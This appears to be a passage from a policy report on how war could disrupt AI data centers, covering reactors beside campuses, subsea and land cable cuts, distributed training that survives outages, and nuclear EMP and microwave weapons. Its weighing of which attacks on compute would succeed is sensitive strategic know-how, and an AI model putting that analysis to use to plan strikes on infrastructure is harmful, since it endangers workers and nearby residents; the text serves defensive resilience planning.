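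X-energy designed its small reactors to lose their decay heat without pumps. If the design works as intended, a power cut would be much less dangerous at an X-energy plant than at a large older one.

### What war has done to nuclear plants

Russia has occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine since March 2022. By late November 2026, the plant had lost all outside power 28 times, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Interfax-Ukraine's *Zaporizhia NPP temporarily lost external power, grid connection restored* (2026) reports that Energoatom, Ukraine's nuclear operator, had counted 16 complete outages in 2026 by November 8. Fakti.bg's *IAEA* (2026) explains that the two organizations differ in what they count as a separate event.

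The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's power problems often started far from its reactors. The plant had four 750-kilovolt lines before the invasion and only one by November 2023. That month, a short circuit 100 km away disconnected the last one (Fenbert, 2023, *IAEA*), and the plant fell back on a smaller line. Crews later restored the 750-kilovolt connection, but it was out again by October 23, 2026. On November 25, the smaller line also failed. UNN's *IAEA is negotiating a ninth truce at the Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026) reports that Energoatom blamed Russian shelling 13 km from a substation on that line. The IAEA mentioned military activity but did not say whose.

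When Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant lost external power, four of its 19 emergency generators started automatically. Staff then shut down two of them and turned off the heating to save diesel, although the temperature had fallen to 0°C. The IAEA estimated the remaining fuel would last more than ten days, according to Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026).

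Zaporizhzhia has survived these outages partly because it hasn't generated electricity since September 2022. Each reactor's fuel now gives off well under a megawatt of heat. If a plant lost power while running normally, its staff would have far less time to fix a failed generator.

Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, said that air defenses shot down a Ukrainian drone near the Kursk nuclear plant on August 24, 2025, and that the wreckage set fire to an auxiliary transformer (S&P Global, 2025). Operators cut the output of the only running reactor, a 1,000 MW unit, by half. The IAEA could not confirm that military activity caused the damage. If Rosatom's account is correct, the grid lost about 500 MW even though the drone was intercepted.

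Three drones attacked the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant on May 17, 2026. Air defenses stopped two, but the third hit a generator outside the inner perimeter and started a fire, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE says 'terrorist' drone strike near Barakah nuclear plant 'unacceptable aggression'* (2026). One of the plant's four reactors lost outside power and had to use emergency diesel generators. The National's *Nuclear watchdog praises UAE response to drone strike on Barakah plant* (2026) says the drone came from Iraq.

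The Emirati regulator said that all four units were operating normally. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the attack a "serious compromise of nuclear safety", according to Gulf Times' *UAE nuclear plant attack 'serious compromise of nuclear safety': IAEA* (2026). World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026) reports that an IAEA mission later concluded that the plant's staff had responded effectively. These statements are compatible because the backup worked, but the unit that lost outside power had one less layer of protection until that power returned.

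Iran reported four projectiles on or near the site of its Bushehr plant in March and April 2026. The fourth killed a guard and damaged a building, but the reactor kept running, according to The Whistler's *IAEA Urges Restraint After Repeated Strikes Near Iran Nuclear Plant* (2026). Iran blamed the United States and Israel for a March strike. Fox News' *UN nuclear chief warns strike near Iran reactor risks crossing ‘reddest line’* (2026) said nobody had independently verified that strike. On July 9 an Iranian official said an American projectile had hit the plant's perimeter. The next day IAEA chief Grossi said the agency had not observed or confirmed any direct attack on the plant, according to Xinhua's *IAEA chief says any attacks on nuclear power plants unacceptable* (2026).

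### What Article 56 protects

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack may release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The same ban applies to other military objectives at or near a station, so it could protect a data center next door that an enemy would otherwise be allowed to strike.

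A station can lose this protection if its electricity gives "regular, significant and direct support" to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A nearby military objective can lose it under equivalent conditions. Even then, the attacker must take all practical precautions to avoid a radioactive release.

A campus that only trains commercial models would probably not meet the first condition, but one that processes targeting data for an army might. In that case, a direct connection could also weaken the reactor's protection, because the reactor would be supplying electricity straight to a military user and it would be harder to argue that the station mainly serves civilians.

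The article doesn't define how close to a plant a military objective must be to count as nearby. A substation 100 km away would be hard to describe that way, even if the plant depends on it. Protection also depends on the likely harm, so a small reactor that can't release much radiation might get less protection than a large older one. Under the article, governments should also try to avoid placing military objectives near nuclear stations, which is a reason to keep military computing away from them.

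Russia, Ukraine, China and the UAE are parties to the protocol. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Pakistan are not parties either. Britain and France joined with reservations that limit their commitment when a station contributes to an enemy's war effort.

Article 56 would not automatically apply in a war between the United States and China. The protocol binds its members toward each other, and toward an outside state only if that state accepts and applies its rules. Both countries would still have to follow the customary rules on precautions and excessive civilian harm.

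### Shield or hazard?

An attacker has good reasons to avoid releasing radiation. Fallout could reach its own people or its allies. Bushehr is closer to several Gulf capitals than to Tehran, according to RTTNews' *Iran's Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant Hit With Projectile* (2026), so an accident there could harm American partners. A country across an ocean from the United States would have less to fear from fallout at an American plant, but it might worry that Washington would treat the release as a nuclear attack. An attacker choosing between two similar campuses would probably strike the one without a reactor.

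The incidents at these four plants give this argument only limited support. None is known to have breached a reactor, which fits the idea that attackers hold back. But weapons or debris hit transformers, a generator, outer buildings and power lines, and a data center next to a plant would stand among similar equipment and buildings.

An attacker who fears fallout could still hit the reactor by accident, if a drone goes off course or air defenses shoot one down over the site. If the data center is itself a target, more weapons will fly near the reactor and more will be shot down there. A strike that suddenly cut a gigawatt of computing load could also disturb the local grid and cause the reactor to shut down, when it would need power from that grid for cooling.

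The campus could lose power even without an attack. Rosatom considered shutting down the Kursk plant in September 2024 because Ukrainian troops had entered the region. An American operator might shut down its plant in a crisis, and a campus connected only to that plant would have to run on its backup supply.

A reactor probably makes a cautious enemy somewhat less likely to strike deliberately, but it offers little protection against a reckless or inaccurate one. It also makes the consequences of any strike much worse. For people who live nearby, the added danger seems to outweigh the protection.

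### Distances and safeguards

Nobody has established a safe wartime distance between a data center and a reactor. Fire and debris mainly threaten the plant's immediate surroundings, so even a few kilometers of separation would help. Damage to the grid can affect a plant from much farther away, as the short circuit 100 km from Zaporizhzhia shows. American emergency plans for radiation cover evacuation and sheltering within about 16 km of a large reactor, and controls on food and water within about 80 km.

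A data center beside a nuclear plant is well inside the plant's evacuation zone. After a serious release of radioactive material, its staff would have to leave, and the owner might be unable to use undamaged chips for months or years. Evacuation would also be harder in wartime. WPSU reports that Eric Epstein, an activist who opposes the restart of the Crane nuclear plant, already complains that the plant's evacuation plan assumes "the best of times". A company that buys nuclear power through the grid can avoid these problems by building outside the zone.

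Where a campus already stands beside a plant, giving each separate substations and lines would make damage to one less likely to cut off power to the other. The plant could also store more diesel and keep spare transformers. With enough warning, operators could shut the reactor down before an attack. According to the formula above, they would have to remove about 4 MW of heat a month after shutdown, compared with 30 MW after an hour. But shutting down would take away a gigawatt of supply, and the attack might never happen.

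Agreements between enemies can help as well. In late November the IAEA was negotiating a ninth local ceasefire so that crews could repair Zaporizhzhia's power line. India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of them every January. To deal with the risks seen since 2022, a similar agreement between the United States and China would have to cover the substations and lines that supply the reactors, as well as any data center next door.

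## Can cutting cables put AI compute out of use?

Cutting internet cables wouldn't switch off an AI data center, and a training run inside one campus would probably continue. A cut could delay a training run split across several distant sites. It could also slow or end users' connection to a site, mainly in regions with few cable routes.

### Three kinds of traffic

Inside a campus, the chips in a training run constantly exchange results over the operator's own fiber, so a cut elsewhere doesn't affect this traffic. The training data can be stored on site too. For example, 50 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each take up 200 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit link can deliver in about four and a half hours. If the campus then lost every outside connection, the chips could keep training on the stored data, though staff would have to run the campus from the site, and any training that relied on live websites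 would stop.

Sites that train one model together need much faster outside links. If two sites have to exchange 2 terabytes of model updates, the transfer takes 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits per second and 160 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. If the chips calculate for 10 seconds between exchanges and wait during each one, they are idle about 14% of the time on the fast link and 94% on the slow one. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a cut can ruin such a run even if a slower route survives.

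Sending text to users takes very little capacity. For example, a million users who each receive 50 tokens a second, at 4 bytes a token, together need about 1.6 gigabits per second. The real figure would be higher, because each message also carries addressing and formatting data, and people upload documents and pictures. But even 20 times as much traffic would fit on one 100-gigabit link. Rerouting traffic around a broken cable typically adds a fraction of a second of delay, which chatbot users would hardly notice.

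Users may still get poor service after a cut, because AI traffic shares the remaining cables with video, phone calls and other internet traffic. AI-generated video also needs far more cable capacity than text.

### Training one model at several sites

Lockwood reports in *multicluster training* that Google has already trained a model synchronously across several data centers. He also quotes Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, who thinks training across data centers, or even regions, is inevitable at the scale the largest runs are reaching.

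Researchers have found ways to do this with much less traffic. The best known is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which works in rounds:

1. Each site starts with the same model weights and trains on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, *H*.
2. Each site works out how much its weights have changed.
3. The sites average their changes and use the result to update the shared model.
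4. Every site starts the next round from the updated model.

With *M* sites, the average change is

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (*θ*<sub>start</sub> − *θ*<sub>*m*</sub>),

where *θ*<sub>start</sub> is the set of weights at the start of the round and *θ*<sub>*m*</sub> is the set that site *m* has at the end. DiLoCo's developers got better models when the update in step 3 also took account of the direction of earlier rounds.

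In the example above, the two sites exchanged updates after every 10-second step. If they exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, the chips would calculate for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160, so they would be idle for only 3% of the time even on the slow link. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker, Nedelkoski and colleagues, 2025) cites reductions in traffic by a factor of up to 500 for models with up to 10 billion weights.

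The original DiLoCo is still vulnerable in wartime because all the sites wait for each other at the end of a round, so one missing site can hold up the rest. Google's newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), removes this wait. A central program, the synchronizer, collects pieces of the model from whichever sites are available, combines them and sends back updates while the chips keep calculating. It leaves out absent sites by giving them a weight of zero. A site that returns after a long absence copies the current model from another site and rejoins the run. If a cable cut isolated one of eight equal sites, the run would lose about an eighth of its compute until the link came back.

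Google tested the method on real and simulated hardware:

- Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that his team trained a model with 12 billion weights in four American regions. The links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can often provide.
- In a simulation of eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.
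- In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system did useful work 88% of the time. A conventional system managed 58% if it could drop failed chips and carry on, and 27% if it couldn't.
- The resulting models scored about the same as conventionally trained ones, with an average of 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4%.

This is good evidence that the method works for small models. A model with a trillion weights would be more than 80 times the size of the one Google trained in four regions. If traffic grew in proportion, training it would require roughly 170 to 420 gigabits per second, which a few ordinary long-distance links could carry. But Google hasn't published a test at that size. The newsletter Data Center Richness predicts that distributed computing will supplement giant single sites rather than replace them, because the largest models still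 need very fast connections between chips.

The simulated failures were also milder than those a war could cause. Most of them removed a small group of chips for a short time, while a cut subsea cable can isolate a site for months. A cut could also separate the synchronizer from all the sites. Each site could keep training for a while, but their models would drift apart. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, a method that keeps the models close enough without requiring every site to synchronize with all the others. In experiments, it coped better with communication failures.

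### How often subsea cables break

Data links between continents run almost entirely through cables on the seabed. The International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC) represents the companies that own and repair them. ICPC's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) reports 150 to 200 faults a year and attributes 70% to 80% of them to accidents, mostly with fishing gear and anchors. The annual number of faults has stayed about the same since 2014 while total cable length has grown by 70%, so the rate per kilometer has fallen by about 40%.

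Most faults don't interrupt service, because operators reroute traffic to other cables. This is probably why so few make the news. Recorded Future's *Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity* cites a count of 237 publicized incidents from 2015 to 2024. At the ICPC's rate, 1,500 to 2,000 faults would have occurred in that time.

### Accident or sabotage?

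Investigators can often identify the ship that damaged a cable, but proving what the crew intended is much harder. In November 2024, two cables failed in the Baltic Sea. Swedish investigators examined a Chinese cargo ship that had dragged its anchor in the area, but couldn't establish whether the crew had dragged it deliberately. According to the International Cable Protection Committee, neither fault interrupted service, and repair teams fixed both cables within two weeks.

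That December, five more cables failed in the Gulf of Finland, one for electricity and four for data. Finnish prosecutors charged three officers of the tanker Eagle S. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether the damage was intentional.

Damage near Taiwan has had more serious effects. In February 2023, both cables to the Matsu islands failed within a week of each other, and residents had very slow internet for weeks. Taiwanese officials suspected two Chinese ships but didn't show that either crew had acted on purpose. In June 2025, a Taiwanese court sentenced the Chinese captain of a cargo ship to three years in prison for deliberately damaging a cable off Tainan. The court did not establish that the Chinese government had ordered the damage.

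The ICPC believes that nobody has verified a case of state sabotage since the Second World War, although it keeps no data on the subject. A government could cut a cable with an anchor and call it an accident, so the lack of proof is weak evidence that states have held back. The peacetime record is also a poor guide to what states would do in a major war. Britain cut German cables in 1914, and German submarines cut several Allied ones in 1917 and 1918.

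### The Red Sea and the wait for repairs

War can damage cables even when nobody aims at them. In 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen attacked a commercial ship, which then drifted in the Red Sea and cut several cables with its anchor (Maccioni, 2026, *The Hormuz digital chokepoint*). More cable cuts in the Red Sea in 2025 badly slowed the internet in parts of the Middle East, India and Pakistan. The National's *Fears of Middle East internet cuts over Iranian threat to undersea cables* (2026) reports that experts thought these cuts were probably an accident.

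The owner of one cable damaged in 2024 said in March that permission to repair it could take up to eight weeks. Crews finished the work in July. This example comes from ITU's *International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience Report of the Working Groups* (2026), published by the UN agency for digital technologies. It gives typical times for each stage of a repair:

| Stage | Typical time |
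|---|---|
| Find the fault | 1–3 days |
| Prepare the ship, spare parts and permits | 3–5 days |
| Sail to the site | 2–5 days, but over 10 in some regions |
| Raise the cable and remove the damaged part | A few hours to several days |
| Join in new cable | 1–3 days |
| Lay and bury the cable again | 1–2 days |
| Test it | Less than a day |

A straightforward repair should therefore take one to three weeks. But the average wait before a repair begins rose from less than 20 days in 2012 to more than 50 in 2024. The number of repairs and repair ships hardly changed, and the ITU attributes the longer wait mainly to permits. In the United Kingdom, where repair ships can get authorization in advance, the average wait is about eight days.

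Repair ships are also scarce. About 70 ships worldwide can repair cables, but only 20 to 25 are reserved for that work, and some of those need days to set out. If a dozen cables failed in a region with two ships and each repair took two weeks, the last cable would be out for 12 weeks, even without permit delays.

Repairs in a war zone could take much longer. A ship has to stay in place for 24 hours or more to make each joint, which leaves it exposed to attack. The Maritime Executive's *Why Network Engineers Are Worried About the Strait of Hormuz Crisis* (2026) reports that one Red Sea cable was only partly working in April because the security situation had kept repair ships away.

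### The threat to Gulf cables

Iran has threatened cables in the Strait of Hormuz as well as the Gulf's data centers. At the end of April 2026, almost two months into the war, Maccioni reported that the cables were still intact. The fighting had already delayed work on new cables. In March, the French company Alcatel Submarine Networks suspended work on a large cable in the Gulf, with the last five kilometers to the beach unfinished. In May, the maritime data firm Windward said that Alcatel had also paused all repairs in the region. Alcatel had not responded to The National's questions about this.

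The threats became more specific in October, when Yadollah Javani, a senior Revolutionary Guards official, said that Iran could target seven cables under the strait if someone attacked its infrastructure. Two Iranian security officials then told Reuters that Iran had plans to attack cables and prevent repairs if the United States and Israel struck again, according to Ynet's *Iran plans to cut Gulf internet cables and block repairs* (2026). They didn't explain how Iran would do this. Outlook India's *The Internet Beneath The Strait* notes that no published Iranian plan supports their account.

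In early November, at least four ships reportedly slowed down, circled and turned off their tracking systems near Gulf cables. Three were tankers under American sanctions, according to Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026). UKNIP's *Iran Threatens Undersea Internet Cables in Strait of Hormuz* reports no confirmed evidence that the ships were trying to damage anything. They may have been surveying the cables or trying to look threatening.

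A successful attack would mostly affect the Gulf. Less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth passes through the strait, according to the research firm TeleGeography. Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait have overland connections to Saudi Arabia, but these might not have the capacity for all the diverted traffic. Iran could also harm itself, since two of the cables land there.

### Cuts on land

Both attackers and repair crews can reach fiber on land more easily than a subsea cable. Early on April 27, 2022, someone cut long-distance cables at several places around Paris within a few hours. Internet service slowed or failed in several French cities, including Strasbourg, Reims and Grenoble, but operators restored most of it within about a day.

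Technicians can drive to a break like this and don't need a specialized ship. A campus with several fiber routes that enter at different points would probably stay connected unless an attacker cut every route. Repairs would take longer under fire, or if an attack destroyed the equipment at the end of the cable, as happened at an internet exchange in Kyiv.

### What AI developers and users would lose

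Cutting cables would most likely slow or interrupt service in places that have few of them. Someone in Kuwait or on a small island could lose access to a model that runs abroad, even though the data center hosting it is undamaged. A data center campus in the Gulf could still serve users in its own country, but its foreign customers might have a slow connection or none, and the owner would lose income from chips that still worked. Cutting cables is therefore a better way to cause economic harm than to stop an AI project.

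For a developer that trains at a single campus, the main danger is a cable cut followed by a strike on the campus. If the cut left only one gigabit per second of bandwidth, sending a trillion-weight model's checkpoint to another site would take about 31 hours. With no connection at all, any training done after the cut would exist only on site, where a strike could destroy it.

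## Could an electromagnetic weapon disable the hardware?

A nuclear explosion high above the ground could damage electronics and black out power grids across much of a continent, which makes it a poor weapon against a single data center. A microwave weapon could target one site, but only from close range, and the chips might restart afterward.

### The three parts of a nuclear pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes about 30 km or more above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that can create damaging voltages in wires and circuits far below. Engineers divide the pulse into three parts, called E1, E2 and E3. *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats* (Humphreys, 2022) explains how each arises.

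E1 starts when gamma rays from the explosion hit the upper atmosphere and knock electrons out of air molecules. Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and as they turn together they emit a very strong radio pulse toward the ground. The pulse can reach circuits directly, or cables can pick it up like antennas and carry a surge into connected equipment.

E2 comes partly from scattered gamma rays and partly from neutrons that hit the air, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Nominal High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Waveforms*. It resembles a nearby lightning strike, so ordinary lightning protection should handle it unless E1 has just damaged that protection.

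E3 is much slower. The fireball pushes Earth's magnetic field outward, and then a patch of hot, electrically charged air rises and distorts the field again. The changing field drives currents through long power lines, much as a severe solar storm does.

The US Department of Energy's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023) gives these peak strengths for the weapons that exist today:

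| Part | Duration | Peak electric field | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Less than a millionth of a second | 25,000 volts per meter | Electronics and the cables that lead to them |
| E2 | Up to about a tenth of a second | 50 volts per meter | Equipment without working lightning protection |
| E3 | Several minutes | 25 to 40 volts per kilometer | Long power lines and large transformers |

Only a small part of the exposed area would experience the peak. For testing, the department recommends fields twice as strong, to allow for uncertainty and for future weapons. Energy secretary Dan Brouillette (2021), in *Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks*, set out the test pulse for E1, which works out to

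*E*(*t*) = 65,000 × (*e*<sup>−40,000,000*t*</sup> − *e*<sup>−600,000,000*t*</sup>) volts per meter,

where *t* is the time in seconds. The field reaches its peak of 50,000 volts per meter after about five billionths of a second, and after a hundred billionths it is down to about 1,200. The whole pulse delivers only 0.114 joules per square meter, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple 12 cm. E1 therefore doesn't heat a building noticeably. The danger is that a voltage far above what a circuit can take appears faster than many surge protectors can react.

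E3, by contrast, produces large voltages only over long distances. A field of 25 volts per kilometer produces a harmless 0.05 volts across a two-meter server rack, but 2,500 volts along a 100 km power line.

### What failed in 1962

Most of the direct evidence comes from a few nuclear tests in 1962. In July, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, roughly 1,445 km away, about 300 streetlights went out, burglar alarms went off and a telephone company's microwave link was damaged, according to Futurescience's *EMP History*.

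Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories later checked whether the pulse caused the streetlight failures. In *Did high-altitude EMP (electromagnetic pulse) cause the Hawaiian streetlight incident*, they calculated that the voltages were high enough to blow the fuses in only some of the circuits, which matches what happened. Most of Hawaii's electrical equipment kept working.

The explosion also damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit. The American Physical Society attributes this damage to charged particles trapped in Earth's magnetic field, so it was a separate effect from the pulse on the ground.

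The Soviet Union held its own tests over Kazakhstan that autumn. Futurescience's *Soviet Test 184* explains that a major aim was to see how a pulse affected the radars of a missile defense system. According to accounts Soviet scientists published in the 1990s, one test blew fuses along a 570 km telephone line, shut down a buried power cable about 1,000 km long and started a fire at a power plant in Karaganda. The buried cable's shutdown fits the theory, because soil weakens E1 but does not stop E3's slow currents.

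These tests are a limited guide to modern equipment. Electronics in 1962 used vacuum tubes and early transistors, which generally withstand surges better than today's microchips. But modern networks use much more optical fiber, which doesn't conduct electricity. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended such tests for the countries that signed it, so later studies have relied on laboratory work and computer models.

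### How badly would the grid suffer?

Congress set up the EMP Commission in 2000 to assess the danger. In its last reports, in 2017, the Commission warned that a pulse could cause a widespread and long-lasting collapse of the American grid. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power-industry research organization, disagreed after a three-year study in which it tested equipment and used scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory (EPRI, 2019). Power Magazine reported that EPRI expected regional blackouts, but that its research did not support predictions of a national blackout lasting months or years.

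The two groups assumed different field strengths. The EMP Commission's *Recommended E3 Waveform for Critical Infrastructures* (2017) uses measurements from two of the Soviet tests to recommend 85 volts per kilometer for the later part of E3. EPRI used about 35. The Department of Energy's current figure is 25, or 50 with its allowance for future weapons.

The difference matters because the current in a line rises in proportion to the field. As a simplified example, take a 100 km line whose full circuit, including the ground, has a resistance of 5 ohms:

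current = field × length ÷ resistance.

The current is 500 amps at 25 volts per kilometer and 1,700 amps at 85. A steady current like this pushes a transformer's iron core past its magnetic limit for part of each cycle. The transformer then heats up, distorts the grid's voltage and draws extra power that the grid may not be able to supply.

David Stuckenberg, a US Air Force major, argues in OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) that EPRI should have used the higher field. However, the peak field is not the only thing that counts. EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) compared two scenarios across the continental United States:

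- With a peak of 50 volts per kilometer and a map of the field based on the EMP Commission's work, 8 transformers were at risk of heat damage in the worst case.
- With a peak of 35 volts per kilometer and the Los Alamos map, 49 were at risk.

The Los Alamos scenario caused more damage despite its weaker peak field because the field covered a much larger area and changed direction over time. A field as strong as the Commission's over an area as large as Los Alamos's would presumably do more damage than either, but EPRI did not report that combination.

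EPRI also used 89 models of how transformers heat up, compared with five in 2019, and found that a single design accounted for most of the extra risk. It assumed that the grid stayed on throughout, to get a worst case for heating. In practice, an early blackout would spare many transformers, because one that is switched off doesn't overheat in this way. EPRI concluded that a pulse was unlikely to destroy hundreds of large transformers at once. Such losses would greatly lengthen a blackout, because replacements take two years or more to arrive.

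The disagreement over electronics is harder to settle. The Commission considered a whole society losing power, communications and control systems together, and relied partly on expert judgment about how one failure would cause another. EPRI studied only the transmission system. Randy Horton, who managed the project, said in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that a pulse would hit everything and that the institute had not solved the problem.

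EPRI's finding that the grid could recover also depends on utilities having protected their relays (the devices that disconnect faulty lines), control systems and communications against E1. Many probably haven't. Humphreys cites a 2018 government survey in which only 3 of 11 electricity suppliers had studied what a pulse might do to their networks. The protection seems fairly simple, since several studies found that better shielding, grounding and cabling greatly reduced the danger to relays.

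Both sides have drawn criticism. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that effective protection would never be built if policymakers relied on EPRI's conclusions. Stuckenberg suggested that EPRI had concentrated on equipment for which utilities could recover their costs quickly. The Commission's members generally described EMP as a threat to the country's existence, a claim that a few measurements from 1962 can't establish.

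Oak Ridge National Laboratory agrees with EPRI about transformers. In a 2019 study, it described E3 as a reduced risk and found that the grid's voltage would stay stable, but it also found that E1 could send surges past the devices that protect transformers. Sandia concluded in 2021 that realistic predictions for the grid needed much more modeling. EPRI wrote the Energy Department's 2023 guide under contract, so the guide is less independent than it looks.

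On this evidence, a regional blackout seems more likely than the destruction of most large transformers. The blackout's duration is uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how much control equipment would fail at the same time.

### What a pulse could do to a campus

Humphreys lists eight major studies from 2017 to 2021, in which researchers tested or modeled relays, control systems, solar panels, transformers and a working power plant, but no AI servers. Estimates for an AI campus therefore have to rely on what is known about other equipment.

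A building with a lot of steel and the metal cabinets around the servers both weaken the E1 pulse, and the optical fiber between racks doesn't pick it up. But power cables and other metal wiring can carry a surge indoors, and a campus can't run without its control systems even if every chip survives. Damage would vary from building to building and could differ greatly between two campuses in the same state.

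E3 would mainly reach a campus through the grid. The Department of Energy notes that distorted voltage from overloaded transformers could disrupt or damage some uninterruptible power supplies. An operator could avoid this by disconnecting from the grid in time, but it would need a warning and enough backup power to keep running.

A private gas plant would reduce a data center's exposure to E3 because it doesn't need long transmission lines, but it might not survive E1. When the Electric Infrastructure Security Council, a research group, exposed a working power plant to simulated pulses, the fields got inside easily. The group concluded that E1 would probably disrupt or damage a typical plant. A pulse might also disrupt the gas network and the factories that make spare parts.

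Links to other sites could also fail. The Foundation for Resilient Societies, which campaigns for better protection, points out that long fiber routes need electronic amplifiers about every 130 km. If an electromagnetic weapon disabled those amplifiers, an intact campus might lose its outside connection.

### A nuclear attack on a whole region

An attacker can't confine a high-altitude pulse to one data center. E1 reaches every point on the ground that has a clear line of sight to the explosion. For an explosion at height *h*, the distance to the horizon along the ground is

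*d* = *R* × arccos(*R*/(*R* + *h*)),

where *R* is Earth's radius, about 6,371 km, and the angle is in radians. For Starfish Prime, at 400 km, the distance is about 2,200 km, which is why the pulse reached Hawaii. Even at 30 km, the lowest height at which the Energy Department uses the term, it is about 600 km. The field is weaker toward the edge, but the exposed area is still larger than most countries.

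A pulse meant for a campus in Taiwan would also expose part of the Chinese coast. One over the central United States could reach parts of Canada and Mexico. Either would also threaten satellites, including the attacker's own.

The main drawback of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse is that the attacker would have to use a nuclear weapon. The victim would see a missile launch, then lose power or communications over a large area, and might expect more warheads to follow. There are few riskier ways to delay a rival's AI project. A high-altitude pulse makes more sense for a state that already intends to fight a nuclear war and wants to disable an enemy's military communications and economy together. In that case, the loss of AI data centers would be a small part of the damage.

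### Microwave weapons

A high-power microwave weapon directs strong radio energy at electronics without a nuclear explosion. Governments can use one against a single building, but its range is short because the beam spreads. The power that reaches each square meter falls with the square of the distance, so a target 1 km away receives a hundredth of what it would receive at 100 meters. If the walls block 99% of that, the equipment inside receives a ten-thousandth of what it would receive unshielded at 100 meters.

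The size of a gigawatt campus also gives it some protection. Stargate Abilene covers about as much ground as a square 1.9 km on each side. A weapon close to one hall would be far from most of the others, so an attacker would have to make many passes to affect the whole site.

An electromagnetic weapon's effects range from a brief error to a reset or permanent damage. They depend on the weapon, the building, the wiring and the angle of the beam, so the attacker can't be sure of the result in advance. The attacker may not be sure afterward either, because a building with ruined electronics can look the same from outside as one whose servers are restarting.

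A reset would probably set a training run back by some hours, but the developer would still have its chips. To delay a project by months, the attacker would have to cause lasting damage or attack repeatedly. The owner would also have to decide, as after a fire, whether to trust hardware that still worked.

The best-known American program is CHAMP, a missile that Boeing developed with the Air Force. In October 2012, Boeing announced that the missile had flown over a test range in Utah and hit seven targets with bursts of microwaves. In one building, rows of desktop computers went dark. The test shows that such a missile can disrupt ordinary computers indoors, but the computers may have reset without being damaged, and desktop computers are a poor stand-in for servers in metal racks. The Air Force and Navy tested a successor, HiJENKS, in California in 2022.

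An attacker that can fly a missile over a data center could usually hit it with explosives instead. Microwaves would spare the staff and leave less visible damage, which might suit a state that wanted a temporary outage or hoped to avoid escalation. Explosives are more reliable if the aim is to destroy the chips.

Microwaves work better against small drones, which come close to the weapon, have little shielding and crash if their electronics fail even briefly. The American company Epirus announced in August 2025 that its Leonidas system had brought down 49 drones at once in a demonstration in Indiana. The US Army has been testing earlier versions as part of its drone defenses.

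### Shielding

An owner can protect electronics by enclosing them in a continuous metal shell. Engineers measure the effect in decibels:

shielding = 20 × log₁₀(field outside ÷ field inside).

An 80-decibel shield reduces the field 10,000-fold, so the Energy Department's test pulse of 50,000 volts per meter would fall to 5 volts per meter inside. A 40-decibel shield would reduce it only 100-fold, to 500 volts per meter.

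Electromagnetic energy can enter through openings in the shell, so doors need conductive seals, vents need metal grilles, and every power cable needs a filter or surge protector where it enters. An AI hall would be harder to shield than an ordinary computer room because it needs so much more power and cooling. Shielding the building also does not keep E3 out of the grid. For that, Oak Ridge favored devices that block the slow currents at large transformers.

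Companies have already shielded large spaces. The trade publication *In Compliance Magazine* describes protected operations centers for several big American companies, one of which needed more than 100,000 square feet (about 2.3 acres). A gigawatt campus would need many times that area.

The cost of shielding depends on how much the owner protects and whether builders include it from the start. Epoch AI puts the cost of everything except computing hardware at $14 billion. Each 1% that shielding added to that figure would be $140 million, or about 0.3% of the cost of the whole campus. Shielding finished halls would probably cost much more and interrupt operations.

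Operators can choose partial protection instead of full shielding. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019) describes four levels of protection, from the cheapest, which permits long outages, to the most expensive, which limits them to seconds. A developer that only trains models could tolerate longer outages than a hospital, so it might shield the controls for power and cooling, keep spare electronics in metal containers and store copies of its model weights on another continent.

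## Where are American and Chinese AI compute concentrated, and who can reach them?

About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The largest American site holds roughly 5% of the country's capacity, and the five largest hold about 18%. China has few conventional weapons that can reach those sites. American forces could strike many of China's sites, but at a high risk of escalation.

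### National shares

The national figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022. China's 10% includes chips it makes itself. The rest of the world has about 18%.

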